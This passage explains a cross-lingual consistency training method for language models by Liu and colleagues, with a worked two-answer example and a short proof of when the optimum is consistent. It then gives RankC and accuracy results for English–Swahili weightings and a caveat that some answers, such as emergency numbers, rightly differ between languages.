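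Suppose a question has two possible answers and translation is perfect. The original model gives the right answer a probability of 80% in English and 40% in Swahili. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for the right answer and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the wrong one. The trained model therefore gives the right answer a probability of 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 73% in both languages. A mistake can spread from one language to another in the same way if the model is confident in it.

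Liu and colleagues prove that the optimum is exactly consistent if $\beta_1\beta_2 = 1$ and the translators are invertible, which means that translating a text and then translating it back always restores the original. The case of two answers shows why the weights must balance. Let $a$ and $b$ be the logarithms of the original odds of the right answer in English and Swahili. After training they become

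$$a + \beta_1 b \quad\text{in English and}\quad b + \beta_2 a \quad\text{in Swahili}.$$

Multiplying the second by $\beta_1$ gives $\beta_1 b + \beta_1\beta_2 a$, which equals the first if $\beta_1\beta_2 = 1$. The two sets of probabilities then differ only in how sharp they are.

That difference can be large. With $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and $\beta_2 = 10$, the right answer in the example gets 79% in English and more than 99.99% in Swahili. This counts as exact consistency, but a confidence gate with a 0.9 threshold would accept the Swahili answer and reject the English one.

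Real translators aren't invertible. The Swahili pronoun "yeye" means both "he" and "she", so a translator can't determine from the Swahili sentence alone which one to restore. The proposition also describes the optimum of the training objective, which a trained network only approximates. The proposition therefore guarantees nothing about the models that Liu and colleagues trained.

The improvements they measured are still substantial. They couldn't calculate consistency as they had defined it, because that requires a sum over every possible answer, so they used RankC, a score for how similarly a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages. They tested nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets covering 26 languages. In their main comparison, they trained five models on general-knowledge questions in 12 languages together, without giving them the right answers.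 The models' RankC scores started at 60.9 to 76.1 and rose by 2.7 to 10.6 points. Average accuracy in languages other than English rose by 0.5 to 9.6 points.

They left Swahili out of the joint training because most of the models did no better than guessing in it. A separate experiment paired it with English:

| Weights ($\beta_1$ English, $\beta_2$ Swahili) | RankC (49.4 before training) | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
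|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.1 and 10 | 56.6 | roughly none | +4.2 |

The most consistent model was also the least useful, because it reached agreement mainly by getting worse in English.

Some answers should also differ between languages. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate cultural differences. For example, someone who asks in Swahili which number to call in an emergency probably needs a different number from someone who asks in English, so a judge that requires the two answers to match would reject correct answers.
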